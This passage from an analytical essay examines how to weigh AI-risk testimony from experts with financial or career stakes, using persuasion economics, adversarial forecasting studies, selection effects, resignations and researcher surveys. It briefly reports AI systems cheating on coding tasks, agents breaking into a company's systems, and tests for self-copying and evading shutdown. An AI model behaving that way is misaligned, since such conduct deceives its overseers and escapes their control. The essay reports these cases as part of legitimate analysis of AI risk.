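The exact size of an equal discount matters less than the objection implies. With a bias spread of 2 on both speakers, the listener's estimate is 1.7 percent, and with a bias spread of 5 it is 1.2 percent. Reznik similarly says that an order-of-magnitude estimate of the difference between the sources is enough for the power prior. His formula supports this for small mistakes. When there is a single unknown rate, giving the old data twice the best weight lowers the probability the statistician assigned to what actually happened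 by about 14 percent. For large mistakes, the direction matters. Giving the old data a tenth of the best weight lowers that probability by a factor of 2, while giving it ten times the best weight lowers it by a factor of 28. A listener with only a rough idea of how biased her sources are should therefore lean towards discounting them more.

In medicine, people who estimate biases can compare their guesses with each other and with data. When Turner and colleagues repeated their analysis using each assessor's figures separately, they got odds ratios of 0.25, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.31. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine such judgements with evidence of how big the biases usually are, drawn from a large collection of earlier analyses. Someone listening to the AI dispute has no collection of past extinction forecasts to compare,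 and the people best able to act as assessors mostly belong to one of the two camps.

The objection is therefore much stronger against unequal discounts than against equal ones. A listener who assigns both camps a bias spread of 3 will get roughly the same answer as one who assigns both 2 or 5. If she assigns 3 to one camp and 1 to the other, that choice determines most of the result, so she needs evidence for it.

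## What a listener can learn when opposed interests argue

Economists who study persuasion look at how a speaker with a stake in the outcome chooses what to reveal and what to withhold, and at what a listener can learn from that choice. This differs from discounting a report, which treats it as a figure to correct. In several of their models, a listener does better with two speakers who want opposite things than with one, because each side has an interest in exposing what the other would rather hide. Under the netting claim, the gain would come from averaging the two reports.

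How much a listener learns from the two sides depends largely on whether she can check their claims. With the right server logs, she could confirm that AI agents broke into a company's systems. But she has only the speaker's word that the chance of extinction is 10 percent, because nobody can confirm that figure.

### When the listener can check the evidence

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, analysed speakers who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. To apply their argument to the house sale, suppose a surveyor grades houses from 1 to 5, and all grades are equally common. Houses with those grades are worth £380,000, £400,000, £420,000, £440,000 and £460,000 respectively. The seller's agent has the surveyor's report and wants a high valuation. He can show the report to the lender or withhold it.

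If the agent withholds the report, the lender might assume the house is average and worth £420,000. But an agent with a grade of 4 or 5 would have shown the report, so the lender can infer a grade of 1, 2 or 3, with an average value of £400,000. An agent with a grade of 3 then does better by showing his report. That leaves grades 1 and 2, worth £390,000 on average, so an agent with a 2 shows his report as well. Only an agent with a 1, the worst grade, has nothing to gain by showing the report, so the lender can value any house whose report is withheld at £380,000.

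One biased speaker is therefore enough to inform a sceptical listener fully, provided she knows that he has the evidence and which way he wants to influence her, and draws inferences from what he leaves out. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between speakers may be unnecessary when the listener is this sophisticated and well informed.

A naive lender values every house at £420,000 unless someone shows her a report, and she infers nothing when no one does. The seller's agent exploits this by hiding grades of 1 and 2. If a buyer's agent has the same report and wants a low valuation, he reveals those grades, while the seller's agent still reveals the good ones. Both stay silent only when the grade is 3, and £420,000 is then the correct value. The lender therefore values every house correctly without considering either agent's motives.

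This works because whenever the listener is about to get the value wrong, someone with the evidence would prefer her to get it right. Two agents who both wanted a high price would leave her as badly informed as one. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition is not generally enough to inform an unsophisticated listener, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

A rival also helps a sophisticated lender who can't tell whether the seller's agent has a report. If there is an even chance that he has none, his silence is no longer proof of a bad grade. An agent with a grade of 1 or 2 can stay silent and pass for one without a report, and the lender's best valuation after silence is about £411,000. She learns the exact value of only 30 percent of houses. If a buyer's agent also has an even chance of holding the report, she gets 60 percent of the valuations exactly right.

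However, more speakers do not always mean more disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that the effect can depend on which actions are costly. Under some conditions, when hiding or falsifying information is costly, each speaker reveals more if the others do. When showing the evidence is costly, each reveals less, because he expects the others to move the listener toward his view anyway. An extra speaker can then leave the listener worse off.

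### When the listener has only the speaker's word

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if making it takes no money or effort and nobody can verify it. Suppose the house could be worth anything from £400,000 to £500,000, with every value equally likely. The seller's agent knows the exact value and wants the lender to settle on a figure £10,000 too high. If she believed his exact figures, he would add £10,000 to each one, so she can't rely on them.

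He can still tell her something. Suppose he says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at £430,000. If he says "low", she settles on £415,000, the middle of the lower range, and if he says "high", she settles on £465,000, the middle of the upper range. When the house is worth exactly £430,000, he would like her to choose £440,000, halfway between her two choices, so he has no reason to prefer either word. Below the boundary he prefers "low" and above it he prefers "high", so he is honest. Her typical error (the root mean square) falls from about £28,900 with no advice to about £17,600.

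*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines what a listener gains from a second expert. In the model, both experts know the truth perfectly, the listener knows how each is biased, and the second expert hears the first's advice before giving his own. If both are biased in the same direction, the listener never gains by consulting both. For example, a second agent who wanted the price £20,000 too high would add nothing to what she could learn from the first.

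If the agents' biases are opposed, consulting both always helps. Suppose the second agent, who works for the buyer, wants a figure £10,000 too low. In one outcome where neither agent would gain by acting differently, their reports split the range into three. The seller's agent admits it when the house is worth less than £420,000, and the buyer's agent admits it when the house is worth more than £480,000. If neither admits anything, the lender settles on £450,000. Her typical error falls to about £13,900.

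In this outcome, the lender learns most from statements that go against the speaker's interest. A seller's agent who calls the house valuable tells her little, but she should take notice if he says it is worth less than £420,000. Hearing from both agents helps her because different statements go against each one's interest.

Even so, the listener doesn't learn the exact value. Krishna and Morgan prove that, in their model, two experts who each speak once never reveal everything they know. If the experts have opposed interests, adding a chance for rebuttal may lead them to do so. This gives some support to watching critics and defenders answer each other instead of reading one statement from each.

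### Why pay two advocates

So far the speakers have had their evidence from the start. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider what happens when somebody has to find it. They assume that the person who needs the evidence can't observe how hard an investigator works and can base the investigator's pay only on the decision that follows.

Suppose a town can widen a road, narrow it or leave it alone. A search for evidence for widening succeeds half the time, and so does a separate search for evidence for narrowing. The town acts if it sees evidence on one side only. If it sees both kinds or neither, it leaves the road alone. It would also leave the road alone if an investigator did no work, so it pays him £5,000 only if it decides to change the road.

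A neutral investigator who searches one side earns his fee half the time. If he searches both, he earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which also happens half the time. The second search takes effort without improving his chance of earning the fee, so a larger fee would give him no reason to make it. If both searches succeeded, he could earn the fee by hiding one result.

Now suppose the town hires one advocate for widening and one for narrowing, and pays each £5,000 if the decision goes his way. Each wins when his own search succeeds and his opponent's fails, which happens a quarter of the time, so searching is worth £1,250 to him. If a search takes £1,000 worth of time and trouble, both will search. The town pays £2,500 on average, the same as for the neutral investigator, and gets two searches instead of one.

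A town that could pay for evidence directly would face a slightly different problem. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that depend on both the decision and the information the agent supplies, and reports that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

Rivalry is less helpful in general than it is in these models. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, find that competition has an ambiguous effect on how much information is revealed. They study speakers who start with no private knowledge and choose what information to produce, and they compare competition with collusion, in which the speakers agree on what to reveal. Competition is sure to reveal at least as much information as collusion, whatever the speakers want, only if each speaker, given what the others have revealed, can add on his own any further information the group could have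 supplied. If only one speaker can run a certain test, his rivals cannot make up for his decision not to run it.

### What people do in the laboratory

People may not reason as carefully as these models assume. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, tested whether adding a second sender leads to more disclosure. In one treatment, a single sender designed a test for a receiver to act on. In the other, two senders with directly opposed interests revealed information publicly, one after the other.

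Some invented figures show what the theory predicts. Of 100 houses, 30 are sound, and a lender will lend on any house that is at least 50 percent likely to be sound. The seller's agent designs an inspection and must publish its results. A perfect inspection would get him 30 loans. A lax one that passes every sound house and 30 of the 70 unsound ones would get him 60, because a house that passes is exactly 50 percent likely to be sound. A rival who wants fewer loans can then inspect those 60 houses properly and expose the 30 unsound ones.

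In the single-sender treatment, people behaved much as the theory predicts. Senders used noisy tests and receivers followed their suggestions. Two opposed senders together revealed more than one did, as the theory also predicts. Opposition helped these receivers, but the two senders still fell far short of revealing everything.

Other experiments used cheap talk about questions with more than one part. If a speaker is biased about only one part, the listener can believe him about the other, so the listener may learn about both parts from two speakers with different biases. In *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2015) tested a small version in which the truth had two parts, each with two possible values. Listeners got more information from two speakers than from one. How much more depended partly on whether a speaker's interests matched the listener's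 on one of the parts.

However, Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, found that senders exaggerated and usually passed on only part of what they knew. Listeners can also fail to use the information they get. In *Communication With Multiple Senders and Multiple Dimensions*, which tested a similar model, the senders gave almost enough information for listeners to work out everything. Listeners came close to working it out when they could tell in advance from the senders' biases which one to trust. When they had to combine messages about different parts of the question, they tended to treat each part as a separate choice and lost information.

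### Does the AI dispute meet the conditions?

In most of these models, at least one speaker knows the answer or can find it out, but neither camp knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a die to show the difference between randomness and ignorance. If you know that at least one face has a star and at most four do, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, depending on faces you haven't seen. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance is the main uncertainty in AI risk. Two opposed speakers can make each other disclose what they know, but their rivalry won't supply information that nobody has.

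The camps do not have equal access to what is known. AI companies can test a model before anyone outside sees it, and a critic at a nonprofit or a university can't replace a test that a company chose not to run or publish. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition therefore fails here, and rivalry between companies and outside critics may not bring out what matters. But companies employ both pessimists and optimists, and an alarmed employee may have the same results as a calm colleague, like the buyer's agent with a copy of the survey.

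But an employee can lose a great deal by speaking, as Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI showed, and each employee may reasonably hope that a colleague will speak first. By Kartik and colleagues' reasoning, such losses can make extra speakers less useful. The threat of shareholder lawsuits pushes a company selling shares toward disclosure instead. Heavier penalties for concealment and lighter ones for disclosure would bring the dispute closer to the conditions in which opposed speakers inform a listener well.

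Each camp makes some claims that a listener can check and others that a listener can't. When an AI system cheats on coding tasks, it leaves records that others can examine. The step from that behaviour to human extinction is an argument, and a listener has no way to check the percentage someone finally puts on it. A pessimist could produce a system that evades shutdown, but no single finding would prove AI safe, so an optimist can only point to years in which the predicted dangers did not appear. Because proof of safety may not exist even if optimists are right, a listener shouldn't interpret their failure to produce it the way the lender interprets the agent's silence.

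The listener also doesn't reliably know each speaker's bias. The lender can interpret silence because she knows that the seller's agent wants a high price. Observers disagree about whether warnings raise or lower the value of an AI company, so they also disagree about which statements go against its interest. Both camps may be biased in the same direction about how powerful AI will become, and in Krishna and Morgan's model, a second expert biased in the same direction as the first adds nothing. The camps' opposed interests are more likely to help with a narrower question, such as how dangerous a system of a given ability would be.

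The town in the example set equal fees for its advocates, but nobody does this for AI. Suppose good evidence exists on both sides, and a rich camp has a 90 percent chance of finding its share while a poor camp has a 30 percent chance. The public will see only the rich camp's evidence 63 percent of the time and only the poor camp's 3 percent. A listener who knew the budgets could allow for this by giving less weight to the poor camp's failure to find evidence. Most listeners will just notice that one side seems to have more evidence. The camps don't need equal wealth, since a single decisive document can be cheap to publish, but each needs enough money to look for evidence.

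The models therefore support listening to both camps more strongly than they support trusting the result, because an argument between opposed speakers can end with much of the truth still unrevealed.

### When sceptics and pessimists answered each other

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to have the two sides answer each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the exercise in April and May 2023 and released the report in March 2024. Eleven "concerned" participants and eleven "sceptics" spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and debating online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

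All the concerned participants were experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events across many subjects, and the other two were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that also funded the project, referred some of the concerned participants, and the effective altruism community referred others. The two groups therefore differed in profession and social circle as well as opinion of AI.

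At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median concerned participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8 percent in log-odds. Even that change may not have been due to argument, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

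Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Both also expected AI to outperform humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent among the concerned. But the sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived.

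The researchers also asked each group to look for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

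That crux fits the distinction between checkable and uncheckable claims. The sceptics were generally unpersuaded by theoretical arguments for AI risk, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without any. Each side could name evidence that would shift its view, but eight weeks of debate couldn't produce it. OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face, which is the sort of demonstration the sceptics asked for, although breaking into a company is not the same as evading shutdown.

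The debate did bring out some admissions against each group's apparent position. Many sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery, the median sceptic gave 30 percent and the median concerned participant 40 percent. A listener who knew only the forecasts for 2100 would have thought the two groups disagreed much more about whether AI is dangerous at all.

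The groups' continued disagreement on the original question is harder to explain. Rosenberg and colleagues mention worldviews that are difficult to put into words and, possibly, motives unrelated to evidence. They found that people in each group would learn a lot about the risk from seeing their own peers change their minds. That could be deference to friends, which would fit Matthew Barnett's view that social groups matter more than money, but the researchers think it more likely that people would assume their peers had seen surprising new information.

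Small shifts in belief are common when researchers with opposing theories work together, even when they can run experiments to settle the matter. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had tried it. About 34 percent described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and about 41 percent gave answers that the paper classed as complicated, such as that each theory had "evolved a bit".

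The Forecasting Research Institute's later work suggests that the gap is narrower for nearer-term dangers. In *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts had so far been "relatively aligned" on the risks of AI helping people to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. These questions have nearer deadlines and more evidence that both sides can inspect. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a review of an earlier tournament on threats to humanity, the institute says it will use questions that resolve by 2030 to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-term risk. If they do, listeners will have a reason to prefer some forecasters without guessing at their motives.

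## Whether experts' beliefs came before their stakes

A speaker's stake justifies discounting their testimony only to the extent that it changed what they believe or say. Many people in the AI dispute chose their jobs because of what they already thought about the danger. This produces the same match between beliefs and interests that bias would, even if no job ever changes anyone's mind.

### How selection imitates bias

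Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 young researchers have no stake in AI yet. A hundred of them are worried and put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. The other 900 put it at 1 percent. Half of the worried researchers and 2 percent of the unworried ones then take jobs in AI safety, and everyone keeps their original opinion.

| | Worried | Unworried | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
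| All researchers | 100 | 900 | 2.9% |
| Safety researchers | 50 | 18 | 15.0% |
| Everyone else | 50 | 882 | 2.0% |

The average estimate among safety researchers is more than seven times the average among everyone else. Someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that safety jobs make people exaggerate or that other jobs make them complacent.

If working in safety also raises each person's estimate by half, because colleagues and donors reward alarm, the safety researchers will report 22.5 percent on average, 19.6 points above the average for the whole group. The jobs caused 7.5 of those points, and selection caused the other 12.1. A discount for conflict of interest should remove only the 7.5.

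Selection needs a different correction, based on who is missing from the sample rather than who is paid. Half of the worried researchers went into safety, so each worried safety researcher represents two people in the original group. Only one in fifty of the unworried researchers did, so each of them represents fifty. Weighting the original opinions of the 68 safety researchers accordingly gives 2.9 percent again. Nobody knows these rates in the real dispute, but a listener can at least ask whether people who thought AI harmless would have had any reason to join the group she is hearing from.

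The hundred worried researchers may have known something the others didn't, so the average of the whole group isn't necessarily the best estimate. An online essay, *The Paradox of Expert Opinion*, argues that the best-informed opinions tend to be the most affected by selection. It cites a survey of philosophers in which 70 percent of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16 percent of all respondents. The specialists know the arguments best, but few people would devote a career to the subject if they saw no merit in it.

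According to the essay, people who already accept a field's premises would be more likely to enter it even if all experts were perfectly rational and shared the same values and starting beliefs. They would only have to come across different evidence and choose the field where they expected research to be most valuable, since a field's research usually looks more valuable to people who already accept its premises. One commenter objected that, by Aumann's agreement theorem, rational people who started from the same beliefs and knew each other's conclusions would end up agreeing. The reply was that, for that to happen, researchers would have to share every belief faster than they formed new ones.

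Selection affects arguments as well as opinions. The essay's writer, who does not believe in homeopathy, expects that in a public debate a homeopath would sound much more technically literate than him. Similarly, people who take the prospect of very powerful AI seriously have probably spent the most time thinking about it, so a listener will find more arguments, and more polished ones, on their side, whether or not that side is right. Rosenberg and colleagues partly corrected for this by having sceptics study the question for weeks. But they chose participants for their existing opinions, so the study can't show what someone with no initial opinion would have concluded.

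Self-selection can be very strong even when no job is involved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 50.5 percent on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2 percent. The paper attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and also to different question wording and AI progress between the surveys. Few people earn a living by attending public events, so pay is unlikely to explain the difference.

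Selection can bring pessimists into AI companies as well as nonprofits. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the aim of developing AI without a catastrophe, and Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* says they attracted many employees who shared that aim. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Someone can be optimistic about what AI could do and still fear it, so a company may attract many people who already believed AI would be both powerful and dangerous.

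### "I believed it first"

Members of both camps argue that their beliefs came before their stakes. In the forum exchange about Mechanize, Barnett pointed to hundreds of comments, tweets and messages, going back to at least 2023, in which he doubted the arguments for AI risk or opposed a pause. He said that, as far as he remembered, he hadn't intended to start an AI company until very shortly before he founded Mechanize. Bouchard replied that similar evidence strongly suggests that Yudkowsky formed his opinions independently of money.

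Yudkowsky's defence is mostly about whether money could have kept him from abandoning a belief, whereas Barnett's evidence is about where his belief came from. Yudkowsky put his income at risk in 2001 by warning the funder who was paying for rapid progress, and the gift of cryptocurrency left him freer to change his mind again.

Astral Codex Ten makes the same defence for the heads of AI companies. In October 2013, Dario Amodei joined Yudkowsky and others in a debate about how to make AI safe. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he had any business in AI, according to Alexander. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

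These dates are strong evidence against the theory that the three men invented the danger to sell their products. Anyone who accepts this defence for Amodei should also accept it for Barnett, since both wrote down their views before they founded their companies.

But the defence covers only the belief that someone held early. Altman's 2015 statement also called for regulation, which in an ideal world would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys". That June he said that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. So when he gave his first warnings, he was already interested in who would build AI and what businesses would result. Amodei's record shows that he feared AI in 2013, but it does not show when he came to believe that people who fear AI should build it. A sceptic would most want to know when he formed that second belief,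 because owning shares probably distorts a person's judgement about whether to keep building AI more than it distorts his estimate of the danger.

A stake can also keep someone from revising an early belief. Suppose someone put the risk at 20 percent in 2015, and evidence since then should have lowered her estimate to about 6 percent. If she has meanwhile founded a charity that warns about AI, and this leads her to dismiss the new evidence, she will still say 20 percent. An optimist who said 1 percent in 2015 might likewise found an AI company and ignore evidence that should have raised his estimate to 9 percent. Both could point to old posts showing that their beliefs came before their stakes, even though those stakes now bias them.

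An early belief may count against the person who holds it. Bouchard complained that Yudkowsky's core views dated from around 2005 and had not changed since, despite the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. If Bouchard is right, the early date is evidence that Yudkowsky did not form his views for money, but also that he has been too slow to learn. A record of estimates that rose and fell with the evidence would be a better defence, especially if some changes went against the expert's stake.

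### What the people who left gave up

A statement against interest avoids some of these problems, because the speaker's stake can't easily explain it. The best-known examples in the AI dispute are people who left companies to warn about what those companies were building.

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for his work on deep learning. In 2023 he left Google to warn the public full time. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that Hinton put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Alexander lists him among experts with no affiliation to a major AI company, which was true only after he resigned, and gives no figure for any pay or shares Hinton lost. Because Hinton had already won the Turing Award, he had less to fear for his career than a younger researcher would. Calling his own invention dangerous may have been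 painful, but the warning also implies that the invention was one of the most important in history.

Daniel Kokotajlo put $2 million in OpenAI equity at risk when he left the company. Alexander does not say whether Kokotajlo lost it, but the loss he expected at the time is what matters for judging his sincerity.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees there must stay for six before any of their shares vest. If he had cared mainly about money, he could have waited two more months. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars, but no published figure supports this, and shares that vest after six months are usually only part of what an employee expects to earn. Coxon said the cost hardly affected his decision, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

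Coxon also kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. In November 2026, Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, publicly asked him why he didn't give them up. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that Coxon agreed they were "blood money" and that giving them away might strengthen his case, but said he liked the money. He has not disclosed how many shares he holds. When he told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, he was describing only one of his two financial stakes. It is unclear how his OpenAI shares might bias him, since nobody has established whether warnings help or hurt an AI company.

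Coxon has admitted several things that a campaigner might prefer not to. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, although he feared that it would. At Stanford he said he was not sure that leaving had been right, because he might have had more effect by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back to an AI company. These admissions make it more likely that he is sincere. They don't show that he is right about extinction, and because he might return to the industry, he has given up less than someone who has left it for good.

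### What a costly warning is worth

Likelihood ratios can show why a costly warning and a routine reassurance don't cancel out. This table uses invented numbers for an employee who would lose a lot of money by warning the public and an executive whose job includes reassuring the public.

| | Chance of statement if risk is high | Chance of statement if risk is low | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
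| Employee gives a costly warning | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Executive gives the expected reassurance | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The executive would probably reassure the public in either case, so the reassurance is weak evidence. Suppose a listener starts with a probability of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The warning alone raises the probability to 53 percent. The reassurance then multiplies the odds by 0.74, lowering the probability only to 45 percent. Eight such reassurances would be needed to cancel the warning, even if the executives spoke independently of each other.

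The result is the same for both camps. A researcher who gave up a job at a safety nonprofit to announce that the danger was small could supply equally strong evidence in the other direction, and a fundraising letter from the same nonprofit would be evidence as weak as the executive's reassurance. Barnett may have made a similar sacrifice. One forum member said that the network of effective altruists working on AI had helped produce Mechanize's founders. If so, Barnett may have lost friends over his early scepticism, although nobody on the forum documented this.

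A sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can be wrong. Suppose a researcher's belief that the risk is high has a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as the expert's statement in the earlier example. If her willingness to resign depends only on what she believes, her resignation cannot have a ratio above 4, however many millions she gives up. For the ratio to reach 10, her beliefs would have to be a better guide to the truth. A listener who is deeply impressed by a sacrifice can easily forget this, because he knows how much she gave up but not how reliable her belief is.

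The listener also needs to consider the employees who gave no warning. If each employee had a 50 percent chance of making a sacrifice to give a warning when the risk was high, and a 5 percent chance when it was low, a colleague's silence would be evidence that the risk was low, with a ratio of 0.50 to 0.95, or 0.53. Four silent colleagues would then more than cancel one warning. It is more realistic to assume that very few people would resign in either case. If the chances are 2 percent and 0.2 percent, the warning still has a ratio of 10, but it takes 127 silent colleagues to cancel it. Large AI companies employ many more people than that, so one resignation may not be evidence of danger once the listener accounts for everyone who stayed. Alexander says that dozens of people have left to warn or campaign, which is stronger evidence, but he doesn't say how many had the opportunity.

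Some employees who think AI is dangerous have stayed at AI companies, however. Evan Hubinger backed Coxon while remaining at Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 percent unless governments regulate AI or companies agree to slow down. Other employees gave their views in interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published after Coxon's resignation. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

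Giving these warnings probably took less sacrifice than resigning would have, particularly at Anthropic, whose chief executive gives similar warnings himself. People who do resign may also sacrifice less than it appears. They may have been unhappy at work and about to leave anyway, or they may already own vested shares, as Mills presumes was true of researchers who left Google after years there. They may be so rich that another million hardly matters to them, or they may expect donors, an audience and a new job. If those rewards raised the chance of a warning from 5 to 25 percent when the risk is low, but left it at 50 percent when the risk is high, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.

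### Surveys of researchers

Surveys can reach people who would never resign in public. Alexander relies on the latest one by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which surveyed AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Astral Codex Ten puts the number of participants at 1,580. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 of them answered a question about human extinction or permanent severe disempowerment, with a median answer of 10 percent and an average of 18 percent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the previous survey, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers. Their median answer to a similar question was 5 percent.

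Alexander concludes that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them. He describes the participants as mostly academics with no company affiliation, so the survey does show that concern is common among people whom the companies don't pay. But neither he nor SMARTmania gives separate figures for academics and company employees, so the survey can't show that the two groups are equally concerned. The Palisade interviews can't show this either because, as Palisade admits, it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and safety team members are overrepresented.

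Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey responded, so nonresponse could skew this result as well. About half of the respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the rest, they would make up about a third of everyone contacted, which is still far too many for a company marketing campaign to explain. Grace and colleagues tested their 2023 survey for participation bias, but such tests compare groups by known characteristics, such as where people work, and can't show what nonrespondents believe about AI.

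Critics also object to the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized how the 2023 survey framed the subject. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, different wordings of expert surveys can produce substantially different answers. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks people underestimate how robust they are because they misunderstand the method, and she answers the main concerns in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Wording could shift every group's answers, so it makes the headline figures less reliable but doesn't by itself explain a difference between company employees and academics.

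Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared people by type of work. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered, about two thirds of them academics. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Average agreement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
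| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better at research than the best human scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

In the top row, safety researchers were least likely to call the risks overstated and people in industry were most likely to, which fits the theory that people believe what suits their employers. But industry and academia differ by only 0.3 points, and only about one respondent in six worked in industry, so chance could easily have produced that difference. People in industry disagreed most strongly with the last statement, although they would seem to have the most to gain from dismissing safety work.

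The large difference is between safety researchers and everyone else, and this is where selection is strongest. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship on AI risk in Cambridge. People who thought the risk imaginary would have had little reason to join. Field puts the safety researchers at about 9 percent of respondents, or roughly ten people, but their averages on all nine statements are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven answered this part.

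Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about the ideas of AI safety. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. He suggests that this lack of knowledge influences how people judge the risk. Their view of the risk could also influence what they learn, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about the practical methods of machine learning, so each group knew most about the part of the subject that its work had led it to.

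Researchers' views may differ more clearly by employer on how powerful AI will become. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that AI would then improve itself at an explosive rate. Company researchers could believe in explosive improvement because their shares would be worth more if it happened, because people who expected it went to work for the companies, or because they have seen systems that academics have not. The first would be a reason to discount their opinion, the second to seek out sceptics who didn't join the companies, and the third to give their opinion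 extra weight.

Comparisons by employer can therefore rule out some simple theories. If concern about AI existed only among people who profit from it, the AI Impacts survey would not have found so much of it among academics. But when two groups differ, the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to their jobs. Even when they agree, selection and influence may have offset each other. A company might attract frightened people and gradually make them less frightened, until their average level of concern matched that of academics who had gone through neither process.

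Questioning the same people before they took a job and again some years later would be more informative. If new employees were already as worried or as relaxed as their senior colleagues, selection would be the better explanation. If opinions moved towards the employer's interest only after people joined, and especially if they moved back after people sold their shares or left, influence would be more likely. Even then, an employee might have changed her mind because of what she learned at work, so experiments that assign stakes at random give the clearest evidence.

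## How far stakes have been measured to move judgement

No study appears to have randomly assigned stakes to AI experts and then asked them how likely a catastrophe is. Recent studies of money in AI research have instead measured how common the stakes are. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers research on language processing, and *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) traces company money through researchers' employers and the funding they acknowledge. These studies don't measure how far the stakes move anyone's estimate of the risk of extinction. The best measurements of how stakes affect judgement come from lawsuits, medicine and politics.

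### Taking a side in a lawsuit

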